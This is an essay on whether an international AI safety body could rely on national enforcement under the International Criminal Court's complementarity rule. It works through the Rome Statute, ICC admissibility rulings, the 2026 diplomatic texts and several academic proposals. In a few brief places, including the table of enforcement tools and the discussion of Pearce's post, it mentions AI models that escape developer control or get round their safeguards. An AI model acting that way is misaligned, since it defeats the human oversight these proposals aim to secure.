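# Could an international AI body rely on national enforcement, as the International Criminal Court does under complementarity?

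## What complementarity is, and which international AI bodies are being proposed

The International Criminal Court (ICC), in The Hague, tries individuals for genocide and other mass crimes. Under a rule called complementarity, it may take a case only when no state is genuinely investigating or prosecuting the same case. National police and courts therefore handle most cases, and the ICC can take those they fail to deal with. Governments are now discussing an international body for AI safety, and complementarity is one possible answer to the question of how much enforcement that body should do itself.

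Suppose a company trains a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability of its time. The company's home state, the country where it is based, has signed an agreement that outside experts must test such models before release. The company releases the model without the tests. The national regulator knows and does nothing, perhaps because the government wants the company to stay ahead of foreign rivals, or because the regulator has too few people who could run the tests. Who may act in that case?

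As of December 2026, other governments may act against the company, each on its own territory. The European Union could apply its AI Act if the company offers the model there, and any country could block the service within its borders. No international body could give the company orders or require its home state to act. Under a rule like the ICC's, an international body could take up the matter itself once it had found the home state unwilling or unable to do so.

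### The International Criminal Court

A diplomatic conference adopted the Court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, on 17 July 1998 by 120 votes to seven, with 21 abstentions. The United States and China voted against it. The treaty took effect on 1 July 2002, and 125 states had joined by January 2025, including all of South America and nearly all of Europe. The United States, China, Russia and India have not joined, and the United States has imposed sanctions on Court officials.

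The ICC tries individuals, including heads of state, for four crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It cannot try states or companies.

A case can start in three ways. A state party may refer a situation, such as a civil war, to the Court's Prosecutor. The United Nations Security Council may do the same, even for a country that never joined the Court. The Prosecutor may also begin without a referral, but then needs permission from a panel of judges. Unless the Security Council made the referral, the crime must have taken place on the territory of a state party, or the suspect must be a national of one. Before opening an investigation, the Prosecutor's office always carries out a preliminary examination to assess whether there is enough to justify one and whether national authorities are already investigating or prosecuting the crimes.

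If the investigation identifies a suspect, judges can issue an arrest warrant, but the Court has no police and depends on governments to make the arrest. The Court issued its first warrants in 2005 and gave its first judgment in 2012, against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese rebel leader who had used child soldiers. It has since issued warrants for Vladimir Putin and Benjamin Netanyahu, neither of whom can stand trial unless a state arrests him.

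### Complementarity and primacy

National courts kept their power to try war criminals when the ICC opened, so a national court and the ICC may both seek to try the same case. *Complementarity in International Criminal Law* (2022), by a committee of scholars and judges of the International Law Association, describes complementarity as a priority rule for that situation, under which the domestic justice system takes precedence.

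The opposite rule is primacy, which lets an international court take over cases from national courts. The Security Council chose primacy for the tribunals it set up for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and for Rwanda in 1994. For example, German police arrested Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, in 1994, and German prosecutors were preparing a trial when the Yugoslav tribunal asked for the case. Germany handed him over the following year. Under complementarity, the tribunal could not have taken the case as long as the German proceedings were genuine.

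Under complementarity, a state's proceedings keep the ICC out only if they are genuine. Article 17 of the Rome Statute allows the Court to step in when a state is unwilling, roughly because its proceedings are a sham or drag on without good reason, or unable, because its justice system has collapsed or is out of reach. Judges decide this as a question of admissibility, and the Prosecutor has to consider it before opening an investigation. The International Law Association committee points out that the rule applies even when the Security Council has referred the case, and that it protects the proceedings of states that never joined. A genuine trial in the United States, which has not joined, would keep the ICC out just as one in France would. If an international AI body followed the same rule, a company's home state could keep the body from stepping in by regulating the company properly, even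 if that state were outside the agreement.

Complementarity does not oblige states to prosecute. The Statute's preamble recalls that every state has a duty to do so, but the operative articles impose no such obligation on states parties, and the Court has no power to rule that a state has breached one. A state that does nothing risks only that the ICC will take the case. Early on, the Court's staff thought this was not enough. The first Prosecutor, Luis Moreno Ocampo, announced in 2004 that his office would encourage national proceedings instead of competing with them, and the policy became known as positive complementarity. It has included giving national prosecutors evidence, advice and training, and putting states that need help in touch with states that can provide it. The term does not appear in the Statute, and the nearest legal basis is an article that permits but does not require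 the Court to share evidence with a state that asks for it.

When states chose complementarity over primacy in 1998, they most often cited sovereignty. The committee quotes the legal scholar Frédéric Mégret, who observed that societies want to be rid of crime and yet feel "a strong sense of ownership" over it once somebody else claims the right to judge. The new court worried them more because it would have an independent prosecutor and would be permanent, with power over future crimes. Governments had a fair idea whom the Yugoslav and Rwandan tribunals would try, but they could not know whom the ICC would be trying in twenty years. Complementarity was also practical, because the witnesses, documents, crime scenes and police are all in some country, usually under its government's control.

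States also had to be persuaded to join the ICC. The Security Council had imposed the earlier tribunals on every member of the United Nations, so no state needed to ratify them. An AI body would be in the ICC's position, or perhaps a worse one. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, each hold a veto in the Security Council, so neither will have such a body imposed on it. The body could do to American or Chinese companies only what those governments had agreed to beforehand. That is the main reason to think that a rule designed to reassure sovereign states might suit AI. The committee sees the choice between the domestic and the international level as a general one, which also comes up over the environment, human rights and intellectual property.

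### What an AI body would have to enforce

The work would be very different. Enforcing AI safety rules means using some mix of the following tools, and each has prerequisites that the enforcer must meet.

| Tool | What happens | What the enforcer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Experts check whether a model could, for example, help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or slip out of its developer's control | Access to the model and people able to test it |
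| Incident reporting | Developers must tell an authority when a model breaks into a system or gets round its safeguards | A legal duty to report, and protection for staff who speak up |
| Limits on training | Developers may not train beyond a set level of computing power or capability, or must pause when they reach it | Knowledge of what goes on inside data centres |
| Withdrawal orders | The authority tells a company to take a model off the market or shut it down | Legal power over the company, and speed |
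| Fines | A company pays for a breach | A court, and company assets within its reach |

Only the fines resemble what a criminal court does. The rest is preventive regulation of companies, and most of it has to happen before anyone is harmed, whereas the ICC punishes individuals afterwards. A conviction ten years after a massacre still achieves much of what people want from a conviction, but a safety test ten years after a model's release comes too late to be useful. Withdrawal orders lose their effect even sooner, because once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone may have a copy that the order does not cover.

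A second difference is that a regulator's failure can be harder to detect. An atrocity leaves victims and usually witnesses, so the question for the ICC is whether the state responded to a crime that people already know about. An untested model may do no damage for months, or ever, so outsiders may have no way to learn that the regulator failed to act. It is also less obvious what a "case" would be. At the ICC, it is a person and their conduct. For an AI regulator, it might be a single model, a single incident, or a company's testing practices over many years. An international body would have to know which of these it meant before it could decide whether the home state was dealing with the same case.

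Any such body would also defer to very uneven national rules. Jianyun Huang, an international lawyer at Sun Yat-sen University, outlines them in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). The EU's AI Act is binding but applies only within the Union. The United States relies on rules for particular sectors, voluntary commitments and state laws. China regulates sector by sector, with interim measures on generative AI from 2023 and no comprehensive law yet. Huang fears that developers will move towards the jurisdiction with the weakest rules. If they do, the home state with the first claim to police a company will tend to be one that the company chose for its leniency, whereas war criminals can seldom choose their national court.

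### Where diplomacy stands

On 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council met on AI, a group of national leaders published a short joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In it, the leaders ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluations. They also ask the members of the United Nations to build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together once models pass certain levels of capability.

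That last request is the closest heads of government have come to asking for an international AI safety body, but it contains little enforcement. The institution would write standards, help check whether others meet them, and call a meeting. The signatories do not say what should happen if the checks reveal a breach and the home state does not act.

The Finnish list has leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, along with Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries; the statement had stayed open for endorsement. The United States, China, France, Japan, India and the United Kingdom did not sign, although the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he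 wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency.

France held its own event on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting ended in a declaration that both governments and companies signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first day's signatories as six states (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain), ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral) and four civil society groups. By the next day the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, according to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Canadian version refers to urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the later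 Dutch version adds "verification" to that list.

In the passage most relevant to complementarity, the signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent evaluation by third parties. A competent authority here would be a national AI authority, meaning any national regulator, ministry or institute that tests models or enforces rules on developers. The Paris text therefore contains the first half of the ICC's rule, that national authorities do the work, but not the second, that an international body may step in when they do not. On incidents, the signatories go no further than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" and what its scope could be. For evaluation, they point to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation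 and Science, an existing network of national institutes that can help make results comparable.

The developers' promises are more concrete. They will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, support outside evaluation where that is proportionate to the risk, and build mechanisms to shut a model down, including while it is still in training or in use only inside the company. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The declaration sets no shared limits on acceptable risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

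China has meanwhile been setting up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its seat. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation meant to promote cooperation and keep the development of AI beneficial, safe and fair. Seven more governments signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026), and Dominica brought the total to 37.

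Of the texts discussed here, only WAICO's founding agreement sets up an organisation, and it is the furthest from enforcement. In August, SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a briefing from a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, described a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, with the leadership still unsettled. The three work priorities are building AI capacity in developing countries, matching supply with demand in industrial cooperation, and supporting the United Nations; they do not include inspecting developers. Two days after the signing, the international lawyer András Hárs complained in *WAICO emerges* (2026) that the founding document was not yet public, so outsiders knew very little about the organisation's structure or budget. Huang's essay, published the same month,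 argues for a WAICO with binding safety standards and powers to monitor compliance, loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites. That is a scholar's proposal and goes well beyond the functions SESEC found in the agreement.

Membership may be a larger obstacle than powers. No EU member state has joined WAICO, and neither have the United States, Japan or India. Hárs thinks China built a new organisation because views on AI differ too much for a universal one to form under the United Nations soon. The camps overlap a little, since Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the September call and the WAICO agreement. But the United States has signed none of these three texts, and China has signed only the WAICO agreement. If there were two rival bodies, a home state could choose the one less likely to trouble it.

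None of this helps with the company that skipped its tests. If it were OpenAI or Anthropic, it would have promised in Paris to meet the standards of national authorities, but the United States, the obvious country to set those standards, has promised nothing. If it were French, its government would have signed too, but there would still be nobody to turn to if the French authorities ignored the breach. If it were Chinese, its home state would belong to WAICO, which has announced no plans to enforce rules against anyone. No international body has enforcement powers yet, so the designers of one would have to settle who decides that a home state has failed, and what the body can then do to a company that its own government has left alone. Article 17 of the Rome Statute settles the first question for the International Criminal Court.

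## How the International Criminal Court decides that a state is unwilling or unable

The ICC's judges decide whether a state is unwilling or unable to investigate or prosecute, applying Articles 17 to 20 of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*. The state may argue its case and appeal, but neither it nor any outside body has a vote.

Under Article 17, the Court must turn a case away as "inadmissible" if a state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting it, if such a state has investigated and decided not to prosecute, if the suspect has already been tried for the same conduct, or if the case is not grave enough to justify the Court's involvement. The first three grounds do not apply if the national proceedings were not genuine. The state conducting the proceedings need not be the one where the crime took place, so a German trial of a Congolese commander could block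 the ICC just as a Congolese trial could.

Judges have read the gravity condition flexibly. The legal scholar Margaret deGuzman, in *Complementarity at the African Court*, gives the example of Abu Garda, a Sudanese rebel leader whose case concerned an attack that killed only twelve people. The judges thought it grave enough because the dead were peacekeepers, whose loss harmed the wider community. An AI body would need a similar threshold to avoid disputes with governments over minor breaches such as late paperwork.

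### When no state is doing anything

In the simplest situation, no state is dealing with the case, and the Court does not need to decide whether any state is unwilling or unable.

The ICC settled this question in the case of Germain Katanga, a militia leader from the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Prosecutor charged him over a February 2003 attack on the village of Bogoro. Congo handed him over to the ICC in October 2007, and a military prosecutor in Kinshasa closed the Congolese file on him the same day. Katanga then argued that the ICC could not try him because Congo was able to do so. Congo disagreed, saying it had never investigated Bogoro because it lacked the capacity. It wanted him tried in The Hague, according to the ICC's *The Appeals Chamber upholds the decision on the admissibility of the case* (2009).

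The trial judges rejected Katanga's challenge. They held that Congo was "unwilling" in a second sense not found in the Statute, because it wanted Katanga brought to justice but not in its own courts. Katanga appealed, arguing that judges could not add to the treaty's definition.

On appeal, the ICC (2009) found that it did not need to decide whether Katanga was right. Judges should first ask whether a national investigation or prosecution is under way, or whether a state has investigated and decided not to prosecute. They should ask about unwillingness and inability only if one of these is true, and starting with those questions would be "to put the cart before the horse". The appeals judges relied partly on the wording of Article 17, which refers to a state's inability or unwillingness to carry out "the" investigation and so presupposes that there is one. They also argued that if a state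 could keep the ICC out merely by being able to hold a trial that it did not intend to hold, nobody would try the suspect.

His lawyers objected that if governments may pass their cases to The Hague, their duty to prosecute means little, and the Court may fill up with cases that national courts could have handled. The appeals judges replied that the ICC has no power to order a state to prosecute. They called it "purely speculative" to think that a state which had done nothing would start because the ICC had turned the case down, and said that serious crimes might go unpunished in the meantime. They added that the Court could still decline a case that a state wanted to give it.

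This is the most useful part of the ICC's law for an AI body. In the earlier example, where a regulator knows a company has skipped its safety tests and does nothing, a body with the *Katanga* rule would have to establish only the inaction. It would not have to prove the reason, which would be hard because favouritism and lack of staff look much the same from outside. A government without the people to test a frontier model could also hand the matter over voluntarily, as Congo did, without a judge having to declare its authorities incompetent.

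### The same person and substantially the same conduct

A state's investigation or prosecution can keep a case from the ICC only if it covers the same case. The Court applied this requirement strictly from the start. When it issued its warrant for Thomas Lubanga in 2006, Congo had already charged him with genocide and crimes against humanity, arguably worse than the ICC's charges of recruiting and using child soldiers. But the Congolese charges did not cover child soldiers, so, according to deGuzman, the judges treated Congo as inactive.

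Kenya challenged the strict view. Violence after the election of December 2007 killed more than a thousand people, and in March 2010 the judges allowed the Prosecutor to investigate on his own initiative. A year later they summoned six prominent Kenyans, including Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, who both later became president. Within weeks, Kenya's government objected that its own police were investigating. It argued that national proceedings should count if they covered the same conduct by people at the same level of the hierarchy, because the Kenyan police might not have the Prosecutor's evidence and so might in good faith identify different suspects.

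In the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of the Republic of Kenya* (2011), the appeals judges rejected this argument by four votes to one. Once the Court has named a suspect in a warrant or summons, the national investigation must cover "the same individual and substantially the same conduct". The authorities must be taking steps to find out whether that person is responsible, such as interviewing witnesses, collecting documents or carrying out forensic analyses. Being prepared to take such steps is not enough. The judges also said that if the police are not investigating a suspect because they have no evidence against him, there is no national investigation for the Court to defer to.

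deGuzman explains that a state must be prosecuting substantially the same conduct as the Court but may bring different charges, such as ordinary murder for a massacre. Judges compare the incidents in the two investigations and, if the state has left some out, consider its reasons.

Kenya lost on the facts as well. It had filed 29 documents, most of them about judicial reform or future investigations, and only two dealt specifically with the case. One was a letter of 14 April 2011 in which the attorney general told the police to investigate the six suspects. The letter was dated two weeks after the government had told the Court that Kenya was dealing with the matter. The other was a report from May in which the police admitted that the Prosecutor's list had surprised the investigators. The report mentioned a file on Ruto with a 2008 number but gave no details of any steps taken in it. The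 government also said that officers had returned to the crime scenes, but it produced no police reports showing when or where.

Kenya accepted that the burden of proof lay on the state making the challenge, but asked the judges to presume that a government's statements were accurate unless there was compelling evidence against them. The judges refused, and required evidence specific enough to show that the state "is indeed investigating the case". In practice this means the contents of the case file, such as orders from the officials in charge, internal reports and records of interviews.

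In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Anita Usacka*, written for the parallel appeal over Kenyatta and two others, Usacka (2011) thought the lower chamber had treated Kenya unfairly in order to save time. It had refused a hearing at which the Kenyan official in charge of the investigations could have spoken, and had given no real thought to Kenya's offer to report in stages over the next few months. She pointed out that an admissibility dispute is not a criminal trial. It mainly settles which of two authorities should act, and she thought this called for a dialogue between the Court and the state. Her complaint has some force, because Kenya was asking for only months in a matter already more than three years old. But the documents Kenya filed suggest that its police had started investigating most of these suspects only after the Prosecutor named them.

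If an AI body followed these rulings, a regulator that fined a company over privacy but ignored its skipped safety tests would count as inactive on the tests. Merely opening a file on the company would not be enough either. Putting the burden of proof on the state would also make a regulator's failures easier to see from outside, because the regulator would have to show what it had done. Governments might well object if the file contained classified test results or a company's trade secrets. The Rome Statute partly addresses this concern, since when the Prosecutor defers to a state and asks about its proceedings, the information stays confidential if the state requests it.

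### What makes proceedings genuine

A state must first show that it is dealing with the same case. The judges then ask whether it is doing so genuinely. The legal scholar Michael Newton writes in *Absolutist Admissibility at the ICC* (2021) that the negotiators considered words such as "ineffective", "diligently" and "good faith" but dropped them as too subjective. They chose "genuinely", which seemed the least subjective and kept the Court from judging how efficient national prosecutors were.

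Article 17 gives judges three signs that a state is unwilling:

- The state ran the proceedings, or decided to drop them, in order to shield the suspect from criminal responsibility.
- The proceedings have suffered an unjustified delay that is inconsistent with an intent to bring the suspect to justice.
- The proceedings are not independent or impartial, and the way the state conducts them is inconsistent with an intent to bring the suspect to justice.

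Each ground for finding a state unwilling depends on the state's purpose. A state is not unwilling merely because its courts are clumsy or slow with a long backlog. Lawyers disagree about whether the list of grounds is complete. Katanga's defence said it was, while lawyers for some of the victims read it as a set of examples, and the appeals judges left the question open.

The definition of inability is narrower than the everyday word suggests. A state is unable only if a "total or substantial collapse or unavailability" of its national judicial system prevents it from obtaining the accused or the evidence, or from otherwise carrying out its proceedings. Most countries with weak police forces would not qualify. Nor would a rich country whose AI regulator had a dozen employees, none of them able to test a frontier model, because its courts would still be working. Anyone borrowing the rule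 for AI would have to write a new definition that covered technical competence, and would then face a question the negotiators in Rome tried to avoid: how good a national authority has to be.

Once a national trial is over, Article 20 bars the ICC from trying the person again for the same conduct, unless the trial was meant to shield them, or was not independent or impartial and was inconsistent with an intent to bring them to justice. A conviction for ordinary murder therefore protects a person from an ICC war crimes trial over the same killing, whereas the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda could retry such people. National courts, in turn, may not try a person for a crime under the Statute once the ICC has convicted or acquitted them of it. This finality is fair to a defendant but would suit AI models badly, because users may discover that a model can do something dangerous six months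 after a regulator has honestly and carefully cleared it.

### Two men from Libya

The Court applied most of this test to two suspects from the same country at nearly the same time and reached opposite results. In February 2011, during the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi, the Security Council referred Libya to the ICC. The judges issued warrants for Gaddafi, his son Saif al-Islam, and his intelligence chief, Abdullah al-Senussi. Gaddafi died that October, and the new Libyan government wanted to try the other two itself. Libya had never joined the Court, but it could still challenge the admissibility of the cases.

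In May 2013 the Pre-Trial Chamber ruled that the case against Saif al-Islam Gaddafi was admissible. The ICC accused him of using his position in the government to suppress demonstrations, including with lethal force. The judges found that Libya's evidence touched on parts of that accusation but did not show that Libya was investigating substantially the same conduct. They also found Libya unable to try him. The central government did not control the relevant parts of the country or have him in custody. It could not obtain the testimony it needed, protect witnesses or properly control the detention centres, and it had not found him an independent lawyer.

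A year later the appeals judges upheld the result, but only because Libya had not shown that it was investigating the same case. As deGuzman notes, they did not decide whether Libya was unwilling or unable. The finding that Libya was unable therefore has only the lower chamber's authority, which makes it a weaker precedent than it may appear.

By contrast, in October 2013 the same chamber found Al-Senussi's case inadmissible, leaving Libya to try him. The government had him in custody and had collected much more evidence against him than against Gaddafi. The security situation had not held up the investigation, and officials were trying to find him a lawyer. The judges saw no sign that Libya wanted to shield him. They looked at the amount and quality of the evidence, the resources Libya had put into the case, its treatment of other officials of the old government, and its use of international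 help to repair its courts.

Al-Senussi wanted to be tried in The Hague. Libya could sentence him to death, whereas the ICC's maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Ruling on his appeal in July 2014, the judges held that a state is not unwilling under Article 17 merely because it fails to meet international fair-trial standards. They accepted that the Statute could be read otherwise, but thought that reading would defeat the purpose of complementarity, which is to get states to hold trials. They allowed an exception for violations "so egregious" that the international community would not accept the proceedings as any genuine form of justice. According to deGuzman, nobody yet knows which violations would qualify. A court in Tripoli sentenced al-Senussi to death in July 2015.

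The rulings suggest that the Court checks whether a state is really prosecuting, but not how fairly, except in extreme cases. The signs of unwillingness fit governments that are too lenient with a suspect. The new Libyan authorities had strong reasons to want these men convicted, so they erred toward harshness instead. Gaddafi's lack of a lawyer counted against Libya only because it was an obstacle to holding a trial at all.

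deGuzman concludes that the ICC is reluctant to find states unwilling and gives them a good deal of latitude on ability. For criminal justice this is defensible, since a flawed trial still punishes someone and the alternative may be no trial. Safety testing is different, because a sincere but incompetent test may miss exactly the danger it was meant to find. An AI body that judged as the ICC did in al-Senussi's case would leave such a model in the hands of its home state.

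### Notice, deferral and challenge

States can claim a case at two points. The first, under Article 18, comes when the Prosecutor is about to open an investigation, either after a referral by a state party or on the office's own initiative. Article 18 does not apply to referrals by the Security Council. The Prosecutor must notify all states parties and any other state that would normally have jurisdiction. The Prosecutor may do so confidentially, and may withhold information to protect people or evidence or to keep suspects from fleeing.

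A state then has one month to tell the Court that it is investigating the crimes or has already done so. If it asks the Prosecutor to defer to its investigation, the Prosecutor must do so unless the Pre-Trial Chamber authorises the Court's own investigation. The Prosecutor may review a deferral after six months, or sooner if the state's willingness or ability has changed significantly. During a deferral the Prosecutor may ask for progress reports, which states parties must supply without undue delay. The process can take far longer than these deadlines suggest. In the Philippine case it lasted from November 2021 to July 2023.

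At this early stage there is often no named suspect, so the strict same-person test cannot apply. In the Kenyan judgment, the ICC accepted that the outlines of likely cases would often be "relatively vague". Judges instead compare the groups of people and the crimes that the Prosecutor will probably pursue with those that national authorities are pursuing.

Article 19 applies once there is a particular case. The suspect may challenge the case's admissibility, and so may a state that is investigating or prosecuting it or has done so. Each may normally do this only once, before the trial or as it opens, and a state must act at the earliest opportunity. Only a state's challenge requires the Prosecutor to suspend the investigation until the judges have ruled. Existing warrants stay valid whoever brings the challenge. During a suspension, the Prosecutor may, with the judges' permission, finish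 taking testimony, secure evidence that might otherwise disappear, and work with governments to stop suspects from fleeing. If the judges rule the case inadmissible, the Prosecutor may ask for a review if new facts undermine the ruling.

So a state that objects in time can halt most of the Court's work, at least for a while. The Prosecutor may still take steps to preserve a future trial, but these would not help an AI body that needed to delay a model's release while the home state argued that it was already dealing with the matter.

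### Does the Court defer too little?

Some scholars think that the judges have made it far too easy to bypass national authorities. Newton's article argues this forcefully, using the United States in Afghanistan as its main example. In 2006 the American government told the United Nations committee against torture that it had carried out more than 600 criminal investigations into the mistreatment of detainees and held more than 250 people accountable, some with prison terms of up to ten years. In November 2017 the ICC Prosecutor nevertheless asked for permission to investigate crimes in Afghanistan, including some by American forces and the CIA. She said that a number of the American inquiries did not appear to have been full criminal inquiries or to have had full investigatory powers. She also found no sign of national proceedings against the people on her confidential list. The United States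 therefore counted as inactive, so the question of whether it had acted in good faith never arose.

Newton calls this circular, because the Prosecutor decides which people and conduct the likely cases will cover and then finds that no state is investigating exactly those. National prosecutors have to guess in advance whom the ICC will want, and states have no right to file their own arguments when the Prosecutor first seeks permission to investigate. The same-person test made sense for Lubanga and Ruto, whom the Court had named, but Newton argues in *Absolutist Admissibility at the ICC* that it makes no sense during a preliminary examination, before there is a case in the proper sense.

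Newton thinks that at that stage judges should look at how the national system works as a whole and presume that its honest decisions deserve respect unless the Prosecutor shows what is wrong with them. Article 18 supports this to some extent, since a state that tells the Court in time that it is investigating keeps the case unless the Prosecutor persuades the judges otherwise. Newton expects governments to stop cooperating with the Court if it goes on overriding good-faith decisions.

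The Court gave much of its answer before Newton wrote. In the Kenyan case, the government had also asked for "leeway" and for a presumption in favour of national courts. The Court replied that Article 17 does favour national courts, but only where there are or have been national proceedings. In the *Katanga* judgment, it stressed that it must respect a state's genuine decision not to prosecute. The Court will therefore not overrule a national prosecutor who investigates a suspect and honestly drops the case. It gives no such protection to a state that has not investigated, and refusing the case would not make that state investigate.

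Another reason to insist on particular people is that a test of a state's total effort would let it jail foot soldiers and leave alone those who gave the orders. Many of the Kenyan prosecutions concerned people well below the level the Prosecutor had in view. The American figures have the same weakness, because they count the people whom the United States investigated and punished but do not show whether anyone investigated the people on the Prosecutor's list.

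Newton's criticism seems strongest for the opening stage, where states have to guess and the Prosecutor's account of national inaction may go largely unexamined. It describes the Court's practice as a whole much less well. When a state could show that it was dealing with the same person over the same conduct, as Libya did with al-Senussi, the judges resolved almost every doubt in the state's favor.

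Governments designing an AI body would face the same dispute, and a state that is home to leading developers would have good reason to take Newton's side. It could point to its laws, testing institute and record of fines, and ask the body to presume good faith. A loose test would let the state fine a dozen small firms without ever investigating its largest.

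## The case for giving an AI body the same rule

Very few people have argued that an AI body should work like the ICC. The most direct argument is *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, a short post from February 2025 on the international law blog Opinio Juris by Oscar Pearce, a research officer at the Australian National University's College of Law.

Pearce is concerned with artificial general intelligence, AI that could greatly surpass human abilities and might escape human control. The post supposes that governments have already agreed on a treaty to prevent this, for example by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. For a way to enforce such a treaty, most writers have looked to arms control, where international inspectors check what states do with weapons and nuclear material. Pearce thinks the analogy is weak, because private companies are likely to develop the AI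 and the treaty would have to bind them and their researchers as well as governments. The ICC is the leading example of an international body that enforces obligations on anyone other than states.

The premise has held up well. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) says that private firms increasingly make the most consequential decisions about frontier AI. It also notes that the members of the United Nations only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights when they adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024.

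Pearce's main worry is the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", in which a company breaks the rules in one country and profits from the result in another. For example, a company could train a forbidden model where nobody checks and then sell it in countries with strict laws. Those countries can inspect developers on their own soil, but Pearce thinks it unreasonable to expect each of them to review what a company does elsewhere, so some international oversight is necessary. Complementarity could then be "readily embedded" in the rules, and their designers would not have to work out from scratch when the international body may act.

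Pearce does not develop the point about complementarity further. The rule would close the loophole only if the treaty itself defined what developers may not do. The Rome Statute sets one definition of genocide, so a state cannot keep the ICC out by adopting a narrower one. If an AI body checked only whether a home state enforced its own rules, a country that honestly applied weak rules would pass, and companies would move there.

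Pearce also recommends Part 9 of the Rome Statute, which obliges states parties to help the Court, for instance by arresting suspects and handing over evidence. A breach of an AI treaty might involve a data centre in one country, engineers in another and a company registered in a third. Even a demanding enforcement body could do little without the power to compel all three countries to cooperate.

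The post concedes that the ICC is often criticized even for the work it is meant to do, that the crimes it tries may reasonably seem far more heinous than a developer exceeding a limit on computing power, and that governments are unlikely to put AI under an international criminal court. Pearce has in mind something closer to the EU AI Act, with its fines of up to 35 million euros. The ICC also tries only people, whereas AI rules would mostly concern companies.

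The Court cannot try companies because a French-led proposal to allow it failed at the Rome conference, as Naman Anand recounts in an article on AI and incitement to genocide. Complementarity was one obstacle, because many countries did not recognise criminal liability for companies and their courts could never have dealt with such a case first. This would be less of a problem for AI rules, since regulators in most countries can fine a company without a criminal trial. The protocol for a criminal chamber of the African Court, which has not taken effect, copies much of the ICC's complementarity rule and would give the chamber power over companies. As deGuzman notes, it gives the courts of regional economic communities, as well as national courts, priority over the African Court. An AI body would need a similar clause for the EU, where the European Commission supervises the most capable models.

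A treaty can reach private companies without the ICC's model. *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023) compares existing treaties and finds that the United Nations drug conventions provide for enforcement against private parties, while the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does not. The drug conventions oblige states to punish traffickers. Llerena would add sanctions on a state that fails to control its developers. So the fact that companies build AI is not enough to make Pearce's case. The ICC's model adds a way to act against the company when its government has decided to put up with the sanctions.

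### National enforcement first

Ondrej Bajgar, an AI researcher at Oxford, and Jan Horenovsky, a legal scholar at Charles University in Prague, propose a similar division of labour in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2023), without using the ICC as their model. They want AI systems to respect negative human rights, which protect people from interference and include the rights to life and property. A convention would list the rights, and courts or commissions would rule on what violates them. National or EU legal systems would deal with the companies, because international enforcement is so difficult. A matter would go to the international level only if a state was suspected of breaching the convention or not protecting people enough.

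They also sketch a specialised agency with a hierarchy of commissions, the lowest of which might be national. A lower commission could ask a higher one for guidance on a new question, much as national courts in the EU can ask the European Court of Justice. Countries would keep some latitude where their values differ.

Pearce's suggestion and this one are both forms of review on failure, in which the international body acts only after a national authority has failed. The ICC can step in only when a state has not acted, has held sham proceedings or has a justice system that has broken down, whereas protection would count as "insufficient" even if a regulator tried hard but tested badly. This lower threshold suits safety testing better, because good faith is not enough to make testing adequate. But somebody has to decide how much protection is enough. Bajgar and Horenovsky give that task to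 the agency, but only where standards of prevention have become clear. They would also give it its own monitoring mechanisms, so it would not have to wait for reports of failure. They admit that a country might ignore the convention, that negotiators might water it down, and that the adjudicators might take on too large a role.

Other proposals come close to comparing an AI body with the ICC. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that calls for a halt to superintelligence development. Under the draft's *Article IX*, each member would have a domestic agency that penalises forbidden research, while an international agency could place auditors inside high-risk organisations. A note suggests that members might extend the Rome Statute's crimes against humanity to cover researchers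 who deliberately pursue superintelligence at the expense of everyone else. Complementarity would then apply, as it does to every crime in the Statute, but skipping a safety test would be nowhere near serious enough to count. *Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes*, which deals with people who use AI to commit atrocities, is more typical of legal writing on AI and the ICC.

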